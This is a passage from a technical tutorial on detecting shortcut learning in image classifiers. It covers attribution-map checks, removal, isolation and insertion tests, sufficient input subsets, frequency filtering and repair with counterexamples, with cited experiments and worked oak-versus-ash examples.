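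The first group of networks did learn a shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, which is 50% for guessing. The group's AUROC fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer correlated with the label. The networks that were trained with the watermark as noise stayed at about 89% on every version.

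The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues made maps with five popular methods and divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of the network's training data. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or noise in training explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

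A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermarks. The experimenters then changed the encoding so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The maps from these two methods therefore depended heavily on the raw pixel values.

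This experiment used one small type of network with default settings and did not distinguish positive from negative contributions. A network may also respond to an uninformative watermark because it needs to subtract the watermark to recognize the animal underneath. In that case, the map correctly shows that those pixels affect the output, but it does not help an engineer tell this response from a shortcut.

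Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness with other methods. They planted a tag in one class of dog photographs and compared each method's map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on a network that used the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 on a network that did not. They also planted a blurred background, and the maps did not reliably reveal it even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

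In one user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who did not know about the shortcut gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation and 4 when they saw none, so no explanation led them to clearly reject it. Among those who did know, only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group had used a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies.

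Some evidence is more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested a method that scores recognisable concepts instead of pixels, using networks trained with a planted shortcut at eleven rates. The scores tracked the networks' reliance on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets, but an engineer with only one classifier cannot make this comparison across networks.

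Engineers can also analyse maps from many images together. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks. Pooling maps this way works best if the cue is always in the same place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) avoids that assumption by sorting the maps into groups with similar spatial patterns.

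An attribution map is a reasonable way to find possible shortcuts, but a highlighted cue still needs a perturbation test, and a cue it doesn't highlight may still be a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map from inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with that cue. This doesn't work for the default class of a one-sided rule, which the classifier predicts when the cue is absent, because that class has no associated cue.

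### Maps of a default class

The one-sided bird network from earlier, whose landbird score is always 0, gives "landbird" a probability of 98.2% both on a picture of a landbird on land and on an empty baseline with neither water nor land. Integrated Gradients therefore has no difference to distribute, and its map is blank. In a real network, noise and common features would fill the map, and someone could easily mistake the highlighted bird for the reason for the prediction.

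Hesse and colleagues propose making the map for the suspected default class on inputs from other classes. On a picture with water, the probability of "landbird" drops from 98.2% at the baseline to 1.8%, so the map gives water a contribution of −0.96, which means it counts against "landbird". The method works only if the engineer keeps the minus signs, which many methods discard, and maps either the probability or the difference between the two scores, because the landbird score itself never changes. The extra maps roughly doubled the amount of computation in one of their experiments.

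A negative contribution may be noise, and even a real one is not proof of a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues found that in networks trained on ImageNet, features useful for recognising one dog breed often responded negatively to parts of similar breeds. Ruling out a Leonberger is a sensible way to recognise a Border Collie, so the engineer still has to decide whether the absent cue is relevant to the task.

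An older paper, *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), searches for features whose absence is necessary for the prediction. It demonstrates this on handwritten digits, where a black pixel means that nothing is there. Hesse and colleagues point out that photographs have no such empty value, since black pixels can be part of the picture.

### Proxy networks and training images

Gradient maps require access to a network's weights, which the buyer of a commercial classifier may not have. If the training data are available, the buyer can train a more transparent network on them and look for suspect cues in that network instead. Rosenzweig and colleagues did this for a classifier that decides whether a street scene contains a car. Their proxy network scores each patch of 17 by 17 pixels separately and averages the scores, so its map shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the proxy's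 prediction. They collected patches that scored in the top 1% for "car" but contained no part of a car, such as those showing rubbish bins and kerbs.

They then pasted each patch into 198 positions in its image, one at a time, and ran the original classifier on each result. The classifier wrongly changed its answer to "car" at 21 positions on average, compared with 12 for random patches without cars. Many of the suspected cues were therefore real, but the proxy was only moderately better than chance at finding them. The procedure also needs labels for every pixel, and it cannot find cues that extend beyond a patch, such as the arrangement of objects.

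*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) adapts training feature attribution to images, tracing a prediction to parts of the training images. The method first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the network's weights, once for the test image and once for each training image. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is positive if a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other, and negative if it would increase it. The method then measures how sensitive this cosine is to each pixel of the training image. When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the method traced the error to a Dalmatian in one training image and to the dog in another, which also showed a sheep.

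In a test on 1,000 pairs of training and test images, Bacha and George kept the 20% of the training image's pixels with the highest scores, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. This shows that the high-scoring pixels affected what the network learned about the test image.

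This approach suits one-sided rules because a training image can contain the cue that a misclassified test image lacks. It is slower than an ordinary map because it needs a gradient for every training image. Its pixel scores are also gradients, so they need the same check with harmless watermarks before anyone relies on them.

### Suspects for an invented dataset

Suppose that an engineer has a classifier for 2,000 pictures of oak leaves and 2,000 of ash leaves. The oak pictures are a museum's scans of pressed leaves, and the ash pictures come from walkers' phones. The intended cue is the shape of the leaf. After the checks above, the list of suspects might look like this:

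- A printed colour chart, which appears in 97% of the oak pictures and none of the ash pictures. It comes first because it is easy to detect and the ash pictures have no equally simple cue, so the network may have learned "chart means oak, anything else is ash".
- The background, which is white paper for oak and grass or soil for ash. A small model that saw only the borders was 94% accurate.
- Traces of resizing, because the scans were much larger than the phone pictures. Attribution maps would probably not reveal these.
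- The colour of the leaf, because pressed leaves turn brown. This cue lies on the leaf itself, so a map that highlights the leaf cannot rule it out.
- A ruler, which appears in half the pictures of each class. The maps highlight it strongly, but it does not go with the label, so it comes last and can serve as a harmless comparison for the chart.

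## Removing a cue, or keeping nothing else

An engineer can test a suspected cue in two ways. A removal test deletes only the cue, which shows whether the classifier needs it. An isolation test deletes everything except the cue, which shows whether the cue is enough for the classifier to assign the label. For the oak and ash pictures, the removal test erases the printed colour chart, and the isolation test erases everything else.

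### Measuring the effect on each class

Let acc_k be the per-class accuracy for class k. The removal effect of a cue q on class k is

R_k(q) = acc_k(original pictures) − acc_k(pictures without q),

and its isolation effect is

I_k(q) = acc_k(pictures with only q) − acc_k(pictures with nothing left).

The second formula subtracts the accuracy on blank pictures because a classifier has to label those too. If it labels every blank picture "ash", it will also label every ash picture correctly when only the grass is left, and an engineer who skipped the subtraction would conclude that grass is enough for the classifier to answer "ash".

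The removal test also needs a comparison, because erasing anything damages the picture and the fill can add artefacts. The ruler can serve as that comparison because it appears equally often in both classes. If erasing the ruler lowers accuracy on oak as much as erasing the chart does, the drop comes from the damage rather than from the loss of the chart.

### Why one test is not enough

Suppose every oak picture contains both a chart and white paper, and the classifier labels a picture "ash" whenever it does not recognise it as oak. The table shows the effects on oak, in percentage points, for three possible rules.

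| The classifier predicts "oak" if it finds | Remove chart | Remove paper | Remove both | Keep only chart | Keep only paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the chart | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| the chart or the paper | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the chart and the paper together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under the "or" rule the cues are redundant. Removing either one changes nothing, so someone who ran only removal tests would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. Under the "and" rule, isolation tests would be misleading in the same way, because neither cue is enough by itself. Removing cues in combination also exposes redundancy, but the number of combinations doubles with each cue tested. Five cues give 32 versions of every picture, which is manageable, but a thousand pixels give too many versions to test them all, so a search would be needed.

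### The pattern of a one-sided rule

If the rule is "chart means oak, anything else is ash", removing the chart turns oak into ash, while removing the contents of an ash picture changes nothing. With 200 invented test pictures of each class, the counts might look like this:

| What the engineer erases | Oak pictures labelled "oak" | Ash pictures labelled "ash" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 194 | 200 |
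| The ruler | 194 | 200 |
| The chart | 3 | 200 |
| The background | 192 | 199 |
| Everything except the chart | 193 | 200 |
| Everything | 0 | 200 |

For oak, the chart has a removal effect of 95.5 points and an isolation effect of 96.5 points. For ash, no cue has an effect above half a point in either test.

A removal effect of zero is weak evidence of a default class if the engineer has erased only one thing. The classifier might recognise ash by both the grass in the picture and the leaf, and rely on either one when the other is missing. A stronger test is to erase the ash pictures step by step until little is left, recording the probability of "ash" at each step. A classifier that uses evidence for ash will become less confident at some point. If the rule is strongly one-sided, its confidence will hardly change, at least until the erasing reaches features that nearly every picture contains,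 on which the default may depend.

### Sufficient input subsets

Both tests start from a list of suspects. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a method that does not need one. It searches a single input for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels or words that keeps the classifier's confidence in its prediction above a threshold when the method masks everything else. The search has four steps:

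1. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Repeat until nothing remains, and note the order.
2. Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, the last one masked coming back first, until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input and repeat the first two steps on what is left, to find a second subset that shares no feature with the first.
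4. Stop when the remaining features no longer reach the threshold.

The first step continues to the end, even after confidence drops below the threshold, because confidence can recover as more features disappear.

Suppose an oak picture has four parts: a chart, white paper, a leaf and a ruler. The classifier gives "oak" 99% if the chart is visible, or if the paper and the leaf are both visible, and 10% otherwise. The threshold is 90%. At first, masking any one part leaves 99%, so the choice is arbitrary. Say the search masks the ruler and then the leaf. Masking the chart next would leave only the paper and give 10%, so the search masks the paper next and the chart last. Restoring the chart alone brings the score back to 99%, so the chart is the first subset. With the chart masked, the other three parts still give 99%, and a second search finds the paper and the leaf. Only the ruler is left,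 and it gives 10%, so the search stops.

An ordinary removal test on this picture would not have identified the chart as a cue. The search combines removal and isolation tests. Each subset it finds passes an isolation test, and masking all the subsets together always lowers the confidence below the threshold. Because the search is greedy, it can miss a smaller subset that would also have been enough.

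The method returns no subset if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues describe such a prediction as a sort of default decision, since no particular part of the input is responsible for it. The default class of a one-sided rule should produce predictions like this. An engineer can run the search on a sample from each class and count how many inputs have no subset. If nearly all the ash pictures have none and nearly all the oak pictures have a small one, that supports a one-sided rule.

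### Classifiers that need few pixels

Carter and the same three co-authors later applied the method to standard image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021). They call it overinterpretation when a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the networks reached 99% confidence with fewer than 5% of the pixels.

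For ImageNet, the original search would need about four billion predictions per image. A faster search used the gradient to rank pixels and masked 100 at a time, which took a minute or two for a batch of 32 images. It may return larger subsets than necessary, but every subset it returns reaches the threshold.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, researchers kept a fixed share of each image's pixels, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet, and set the rest to zero. They tested the original network on these images and also trained new networks only on them. The table includes figures from the paper's supplement, and all of them are accuracies on test images.

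| Data and network | Full images | Selected pixels, original network | Selected pixels, new network | Random pixels, original network | Random pixels, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 0.8% | 64.5% |

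Four volunteers who saw only the selected 5% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images classified 19.2% of the images correctly. They reached 68.2% with half the pixels, and people get about 94% on full images. But the networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. In ImageNet photographs, the pixels that were enough for a network to predict "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

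The isolation tests on the original networks show that a few scattered pixels are enough for a network to classify an image. They do not show that the network ignores everything else when it sees the full image. The selected pixels were also specific to one network. Another network of the same design, trained on the same data, got only 25.8% right on pixels selected with the first. The two networks may have learned different cues, or a search through so many combinations of pixels may find some that happen to suit one network.

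Carter and colleagues use the new networks to answer the second suspicion, arguing that a network trained on meaningless pixels could not classify new images. But the selection itself may pass on information, because the original network's prediction determines which pixels are kept. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a network on only the positions of the pixels that an attribution method had selected, not their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images. They did not test pixels from the subset search, so the size of the leak there is unknown. Such a leak would explain why the new networks matched the original ones so closely. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still corrects for this leak with the method Rong and colleagues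 proposed for filling in removed pixels.

The ImageNet result is also less striking because a new network trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, only seven points less than with the selected pixels. Pixels scattered evenly over a photograph preserve much of its large-scale structure, so a network can classify the photograph from 10% of its pixels without having to rely on a shortcut.

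The networks' errors are stronger evidence that small subsets matter in practice. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence would normally mean that more pixels were needed. Subset size also varied greatly by class, averaging 40% of the image for "English foxhound" on ImageNet but 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat. A class with very small subsets is worth checking, because a network needs few pixels to predict it.

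### Removing frequencies

Some cues have no separate location that an engineer could erase. A texture may cover the whole animal, and lens blur covers the whole picture. Frequency filtering can remove or isolate many such cues for testing.

It relies on the fact that any image is a sum of striped patterns. In each pattern the brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave, with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. For a grey image of width W and height H, the brightness at position (x, y) is

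Σ A(u, v) cos(2π(ux/W + vy/H) + φ(u, v)),

where the sum runs over all the frequencies (u, v). The amplitude A is the contrast of a pattern, and the phase φ determines where its stripes lie. Patterns with few, wide stripes have low frequencies and carry the overall brightness and large shapes. Patterns with many, narrow stripes have high frequencies and carry fine texture and sharp edges.

The Fourier transform calculates the amplitude and phase of each wave pattern in an image from its pixels, and the inverse transform adds the patterns up to recover the image. To remove a frequency, an engineer sets its amplitude to zero before applying the inverse transform. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 10, 20 consists of a constant 15 and a wave that alternates between −5 and 5. Without the wave, all four pixels have brightness 15. A colour image has three sums, one for each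 of red, green and blue.

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, first studied these shortcuts in four synthetic datasets. They divided the frequencies into four bands, from lowest to highest, and singled out a different band in each dataset. Every dataset had four classes:

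- The first class contained the other three bands, plus a special pattern of frequencies that no other class had.
- The second contained the same three bands without the pattern.
- The third contained all four bands.
- The fourth contained only the singled-out band.

The networks learned the fourth class first in all four datasets, then the class with the special pattern. This order held even when the fourth class had only the highest frequencies. Earlier work had found that networks learn low frequencies first in regression, where they predict a number instead of a class. In these classification tasks, the order depended on how distinctive a class was.

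Wang and colleagues then removed two of the four bands from the test images. Accuracy on the third class changed by only one percentage point in two of the datasets, falling in one and rising in the other. That class was supposed to be recognisable by its full range of frequencies, but the networks needed only part of that range.

For photographs, they first compared each class's average amplitude in the data with that of every other class at each frequency. A class gained a point for each comparison in which its amplitude was higher and lost a point for each in which it was lower. In a ten-class selection from ImageNet, zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds scored low at almost all frequencies. The network learned these two classes fastest. A class can evidently stand out by having less of something, which a search for added marks such as watermarks would miss.

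Next, they deleted one frequency at a time from all the images of a class, measured how much the loss rose, and ranked the frequencies by this increase. The top 5% formed a map of the frequencies that mattered most for the class. They then kept only those frequencies in every test image, whatever its class. The table shows four of the clearest results. Its last two columns give the share of images from the other nine classes that the network assigned to the class the map was made for.

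| Network and class | Recall, full images | Recall, filtered images | Other classes drawn in, full images | Other classes drawn in, filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| ResNet18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| VGG16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| ResNet18 trained on images with altered textures, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 1.1% | 54.7% |

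In the last row, the network labelled more than half of the ships, frogs and other images "Siamese cat" when those images kept only that class's frequencies. Training with altered textures is a common way to make networks rely on shape, but here it replaced one shortcut with another.

Numbers like these could mean either that the frequencies are a specific cue for Siamese cats or that the network predicts "Siamese cat" for any heavily filtered image. An engineer can find out which by also filtering the images with the maps of the other classes. The network would predict "Siamese cat" under most of the maps if that were its default class, but only under the Siamese cat map if the frequencies were a specific cue.

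The evidence about zebras also includes unfiltered images. A network classified a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra with high confidence. On a new test set of drawings, toys and sculptures, in which horses replaced zebras, ResNet18 recognised only 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% over all ten classes.

### Frequency shortcuts in all of ImageNet

Ranking frequencies by deleting them one at a time has the same weakness as any test that removes a single cue. If two frequencies are interchangeable, deleting either one hardly raises the loss, so both rank low. The ranking is also slow and would take an estimated 354 days for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) replaced it with a search that took about nine days.

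The new search tests frequencies in groups, filtering the images to keep one group and remove the rest. It divides the frequencies into large blocks and draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the blocks. For each class, it keeps the selections with the lowest loss, divides them into smaller blocks and draws again. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies are left. On the ten-class dataset, the sets found this way were enough for the network to recognise 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen, compared with 8% and 2% for the older ranking with the same type of network.

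For all of ImageNet, they counted a class as subject to a shortcut if the network's recall on images filtered for that class exceeded a threshold. The table gives the number of such classes out of 1,000. ViT-B is a transformer for images, and CCT is a transformer that also uses convolutions.

| Network | Recall above 10% | Recall above 50% | Recall above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
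| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Whether frequency shortcuts are common in ImageNet classifiers therefore depends on the threshold and on how much of the image remains. With 22% of the frequencies, ResNet18 had 642 classes above the 50% threshold, but those images looked almost the same as the originals, so high recall on them doesn't indicate a shortcut. Any report of such a count should include both the threshold and the percentage of frequencies kept.

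The count uses only recall, which ignores images of other classes, so it cannot distinguish a class the model recognizes by a specific cue from one it assigns by default. For ResNet18, the only class above 90% was "window screen", with a recall of 94% on filtered images and 66% on full ones. A window screen is a fine, regular grid, and strong filtering often leaves regular stripes in any photograph, so ResNet18 may well have given other filtered images the same label.

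These shortcuts were not always harmful. Classes above the threshold had higher recall than the rest on ordinary images and on images with noise or blur, which leave much of the texture intact, but did worse on cartoons and paintings. CCT had the most shortcut classes but classified 57.7% of the corrupted images correctly. ResNet50, which was about as accurate as CCT on ordinary images, classified 48.9% correctly. An isolation test can show that a set of frequencies is enough for a prediction, but the network may have learned other cues as well.

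### Foreground-only and shortcut-only inputs

When the intended cue and the shortcut cue lie in separate parts of an image, an engineer can isolate each and compare the results. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this to evaluate explanation-guided training, which pushes a network towards regions people have marked as relevant. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background for each class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

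The foreground-only inputs showed the clothing on a plain average background. The shortcut-only inputs showed the square, the background photograph or the colour cast without the clothing. In the background photographs, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced the clothing with the average background so that its outline would not reveal the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that blacking out sunglasses or an obelisk did relatively little harm to classification because the hole had the same shape as the object. A filled area can show the outline too, so covering the object with a larger, neutral shape such as a circle is safer.

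The comparison produces one number, the foreground preference:

Φ = accuracy on foreground-only inputs − accuracy on shortcut-only inputs.

Without explanation-guided training, the convolutional network's preference was negative for the coloured square at all three strengths, meaning it favoured the square over the clothing even when the square had matched the label only half the time. For backgrounds and colour casts, the network mostly favoured the clothing at 50% and the shortcut at 95%. The preference does not compare the two cues on equal terms, because a coloured square is very easy to recognise, while clothing can be hard to identify even for a network that relies on nothing else. Dembinsky and colleagues note that the preference can also rise because shortcut-only accuracy falls, without any gain on the foreground, so they report both accuracies.

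Calculating the preference for each class can distinguish a one-sided rule from a two-sided shortcut. Suppose the classifier labels an image oak if it contains the chart and ash otherwise. Shown only leaves, it gets 0% of oak and 100% of ash right. Shown only charts for oak and only grass for ash, it gets everything right. Its average preference is −50 points, the same as for a two-sided shortcut that guesses at random when both chart and grass are missing. But the one-sided rule gives −100 for oak and 0 for ash, while the two-sided shortcut gives −50 for each class.

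### Removing a cue inside the network

An engineer who has access to a network's inner layers can also try to remove a cue partway through the calculation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, asked up to which layer this still works. They used two versions of the same image, one with the cue and one without, and ran both through the network. At a chosen layer, they took the features at the cue's location from the second run and put them in place of those in the first. The network then completed the calculation from this mixture. They repeated this for each layer and measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

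W = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue).

Wang and Lu call W withdrawability. If the predicted class scores 8 with the cue, 3 without it and 4 after the replacement, W is (8 − 4) / (8 − 3) = 0.8. They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's location.

The experiments used a convolutional network and a transformer, with images of birds on land or water backgrounds and of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. In 80% to 89% of cases, locality fell before withdrawability, meaning that information about the cue had begun to spread to other positions, but replacing the features at its original location still reversed most of its effect. Withdrawability fell deeper in the network, and in 86% to 93% of cases it stayed low over several layers. This sustained drop began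 at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and the data.

The subtitle of *Inference Dynamics*, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", is true only of removal inside the network. Erasing a cue from the input removes its whole effect by definition, because W is measured relative to that effect. The result therefore doesn't undermine ordinary removal tests. But if editing only a cue's location in a late layer produces no change, the network may still be using the cue.

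Wang and Lu included a cue only if erasing it lowered the predicted class's score by at least a set amount. This excludes cues with a perfect substitute elsewhere in the image. It also excludes the default class of a strictly one-sided rule, because erasing any part of the image leaves that class's score unchanged. The depths they report therefore apply to classes for which the network has learned a cue.

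## Adding a cue to another class, or putting two cues in conflict

A classifier with a one-sided rule looks for one class's cue and predicts the default class when that cue is absent. Erasing parts of a default-class picture therefore reveals little, but adding the other class's cue should change the prediction.

In an insertion test, the engineer adds a cue to examples of a class that normally lacks it and counts how many predictions follow the cue. For a cue q that goes with class A, the insertion effect on another class k is

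J_k(q) = share of class k labelled A with q added − share of class k labelled A originally.

Suppose the classifier labels none of 200 ash pictures "oak" at first, but labels 190 of them "oak" after the engineer pastes in the colour chart. The insertion effect is then 95 percentage points. Pasting anything covers part of the picture and adds new edges, so the engineer should also paste in the ruler, which should have almost no effect.

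In a conflict test, the engineer shows the classifier two cues that point to different classes and records which one determines the prediction. An insertion test is also a conflict test if the picture still contains a cue for its own class that the classifier uses. As an example, the table gives the probability of "waterbird" for the two bird networks from earlier, one that uses both water and land and one that uses only water.

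| Change to the background | Two-sided shortcut | One-sided shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land, water added | from 1.8% to 50% | from 1.8% to 98.2% |
| Waterbird on water, land added | from 98.2% to 50% | stays at 98.2% |
| Landbird, land replaced by water | from 1.8% to 98.2% | from 1.8% to 98.2% |
| Waterbird, water replaced by land | from 98.2% to 1.8% | from 98.2% to 1.8% |

A network that recognised the birds would not change its answers in any row. Adding each cue to the other class distinguishes the two shortcuts, because adding land has no effect on the one-sided network. Swapping the backgrounds does not, because it removes one cue and adds the other at the same time.

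### Matched, mismatched and random patterns

Researchers have used a version of the swap on networks trained with deliberately poisoned data. Some owners of image collections want to stop others from training on their pictures, so they add a different pattern to each class before publishing them. A network trained on the result learns the patterns and performs badly on clean pictures. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, checked whether this was really what such networks had learned. They added patterns to test pictures in three ways and worked out what a pure shortcut would score with K classes:

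- If every picture gets the pattern of its own class, accuracy should be 100%.
- If every picture gets the pattern of the next class on the list, accuracy should be 0%.
- If every picture gets a random pattern, the pattern is right one time in K, so accuracy should be 1/K.

They applied this check to four poisoning methods on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Pattern | Matched | Mismatched | Random |
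|---|---|---|---|
| Pure shortcut, expected | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| A different blur for each class | 93.2% | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| One altered pixel | 86.3% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Noise generated by a rule for each class | 100% | 0% | 10.4% |
| A coarse grid of added colour | 99.99% | 0.3% | 10.4% |

The patterns almost completely determined the predictions of the last two networks. The other two made some use of the picture or did not always detect the pattern.

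The random condition also provides a check on the mismatched one. If all wrong patterns were equally misleading, accuracy in the random condition would be a tenth of the matched figure plus nine tenths of the mismatched figure. For the blur this gives 15.1%, close to the measured 14.9%. For the single pixel it gives 9.4%, three points below the measured accuracy, so the next class's pixel was probably more misleading than the average wrong pixel. Testing only one wrong pattern per class can therefore overestimate a shortcut's effect.

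The three conditions cannot reveal a default class, because a one-sided rule and a two-sided shortcut both score 100% with matched cues and 0% with swapped ones. To find one, the engineer needs to add a fourth condition with no pattern and count the predicted labels class by class. The network trained on blurred pictures scored 23.3% on clean ones, but this average does not show whether a single label accounted for most of the errors.

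Real pictures can sometimes replace edited ones in a conflict test. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data was X-rayed from the front and every normal heart from the back. The trained network correctly classified 98.2% of test pictures with the same pairing and 39.6% of 53 pictures with the opposite pairing. Using real pictures avoids editing artefacts, but the two groups of patients may differ in other ways. The 39.6% score is well above zero, so the network did not rely only on the direction of the X-ray.

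### Shortcuts planted in one class

Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of every training picture of a sheep and left the cow pictures unchanged. On test pictures without squares, the network often labelled sheep as cows. We would expect this if the network had learned a one-sided rule, answering "sheep" when it saw a square and "cow" by default.

They measured the effect of a similar patch more systematically with dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10. They put the patch on a share of the dog pictures, trained a small convolutional network from scratch, and repeated this for 17 shares between 0% and 100%. They then tested the network on dogs without the patch, to see whether it needed the patch to recognize a dog, and on ships with the patch, to see whether the patch could outweigh the ship's appearance.

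Accuracy fell on both groups as the share rose, but it fell much sooner on the ships. The network could still recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it. Bacha and George point out that the patch never appeared on a ship in training, so nothing taught the network to ignore it there. Unpatched dogs did appear in training until the share reached 100%, and the network had to recognise them by other cues. At moderate shares, a removal test on the dogs would therefore have shown little wrong with the network, even though an insertion test on the ships could already expose its reliance on the patch.

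A mark that always appears with a class does not always become a shortcut. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu and Shi, 2025) trained networks to sort pictures into four broad categories. Every picture in two of the categories had a small magenta patch in the top left corner, and no picture in the other two did. A network could use the patch to narrow the choice to two categories, but not to choose between them. Some networks learned only this task, while others had first learned eight different categories without patches.

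For the two patched categories, the networks trained from scratch had 62.8% accuracy with the patch and 60.8% with a black square over it. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Four of the five methods for training networks on one task after another gave about 60% with the patch and 68% to 70% with the black square, so the patch seems to have lowered their accuracy. The fifth method scored lower, but its accuracy also rose when the square covered the patch.

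This result needs replication because Gu and Shi used four random seeds, and parts of their text contradict their results table on the direction of the effects. The black square is also a visible mark in the same corner, so a network that had learned to detect anything unusual there might respond to it as it did to the magenta patch. Adding the patch to the two unmarked categories would have tested more directly whether the networks used it to choose between the pairs.

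### A marker on automobiles

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a network that had already learned a class properly could switch to a shortcut. They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures for 30 passes through the data, then continued training after adding a faint 4-by-4-pixel marker to the lower right corner of every automobile picture. They kept all the labels correct.

In the insertion test, adding the marker to 9,000 test pictures of the other nine classes changed 33.5% of the predictions, compared with 1.2% for the same networks before they had seen the marker. The networks had also become worse at recognising unmarked automobiles, with an accuracy of 48.3%. In a related series of runs, this accuracy was about 90% before the marker appeared, 78% after ten passes with it, and around 60% after twenty or more. Learning the intended cue first did not keep the networks from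 relying on an easier one once it became available.

The 33.5% includes all changed predictions, not just changes to "automobile". Counting only changes to "automobile" would measure more precisely whether predictions followed the marker. The size of the effect also depends on the marker's strength. In trial runs, the share of changed predictions rose by 13 points with a marker half as strong as the one in the main experiment and by 42 points with one 50% stronger. Zhang and colleagues chose a strength that produced a rise of at least 30 points, so their figure is not an estimate of how strong such shortcuts usually are.

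They then tried to repair the networks with a small set of counterexamples. About half were correctly labeled pictures of other classes with the marker added, and the rest were unmarked automobiles. A control group of networks received the same pictures without any markers. Both groups also continued to train on a sample of ordinary data.

| Size of the set | Changed predictions, with counterexamples | Changed predictions, control |
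|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 10 pictures | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 pictures | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 pictures | 5.8% | 25.7% |

With 50 pictures, accuracy on unmarked automobiles rose to 80.5%. In the control, further training on unmarked pictures weakened the shortcut only a little, so most of the improvement came from training on other classes with the marker. Even 200 pictures did not bring the figure down to the original 1.2%. The same updates did not evidently harm networks that had never learned the shortcut. This repair was possible because the experimenters knew the marker and could add it to any picture.

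### Editing a cue with a diffusion model

Coloured patches are easy to paste into images, as researchers have done with photographs of skin lesions, but a pacemaker is harder to add to or remove from a chest X-ray convincingly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, a method for such cases. It produces a counterfactual, a version of the same picture as it might have looked with or without the suspected shortcut.

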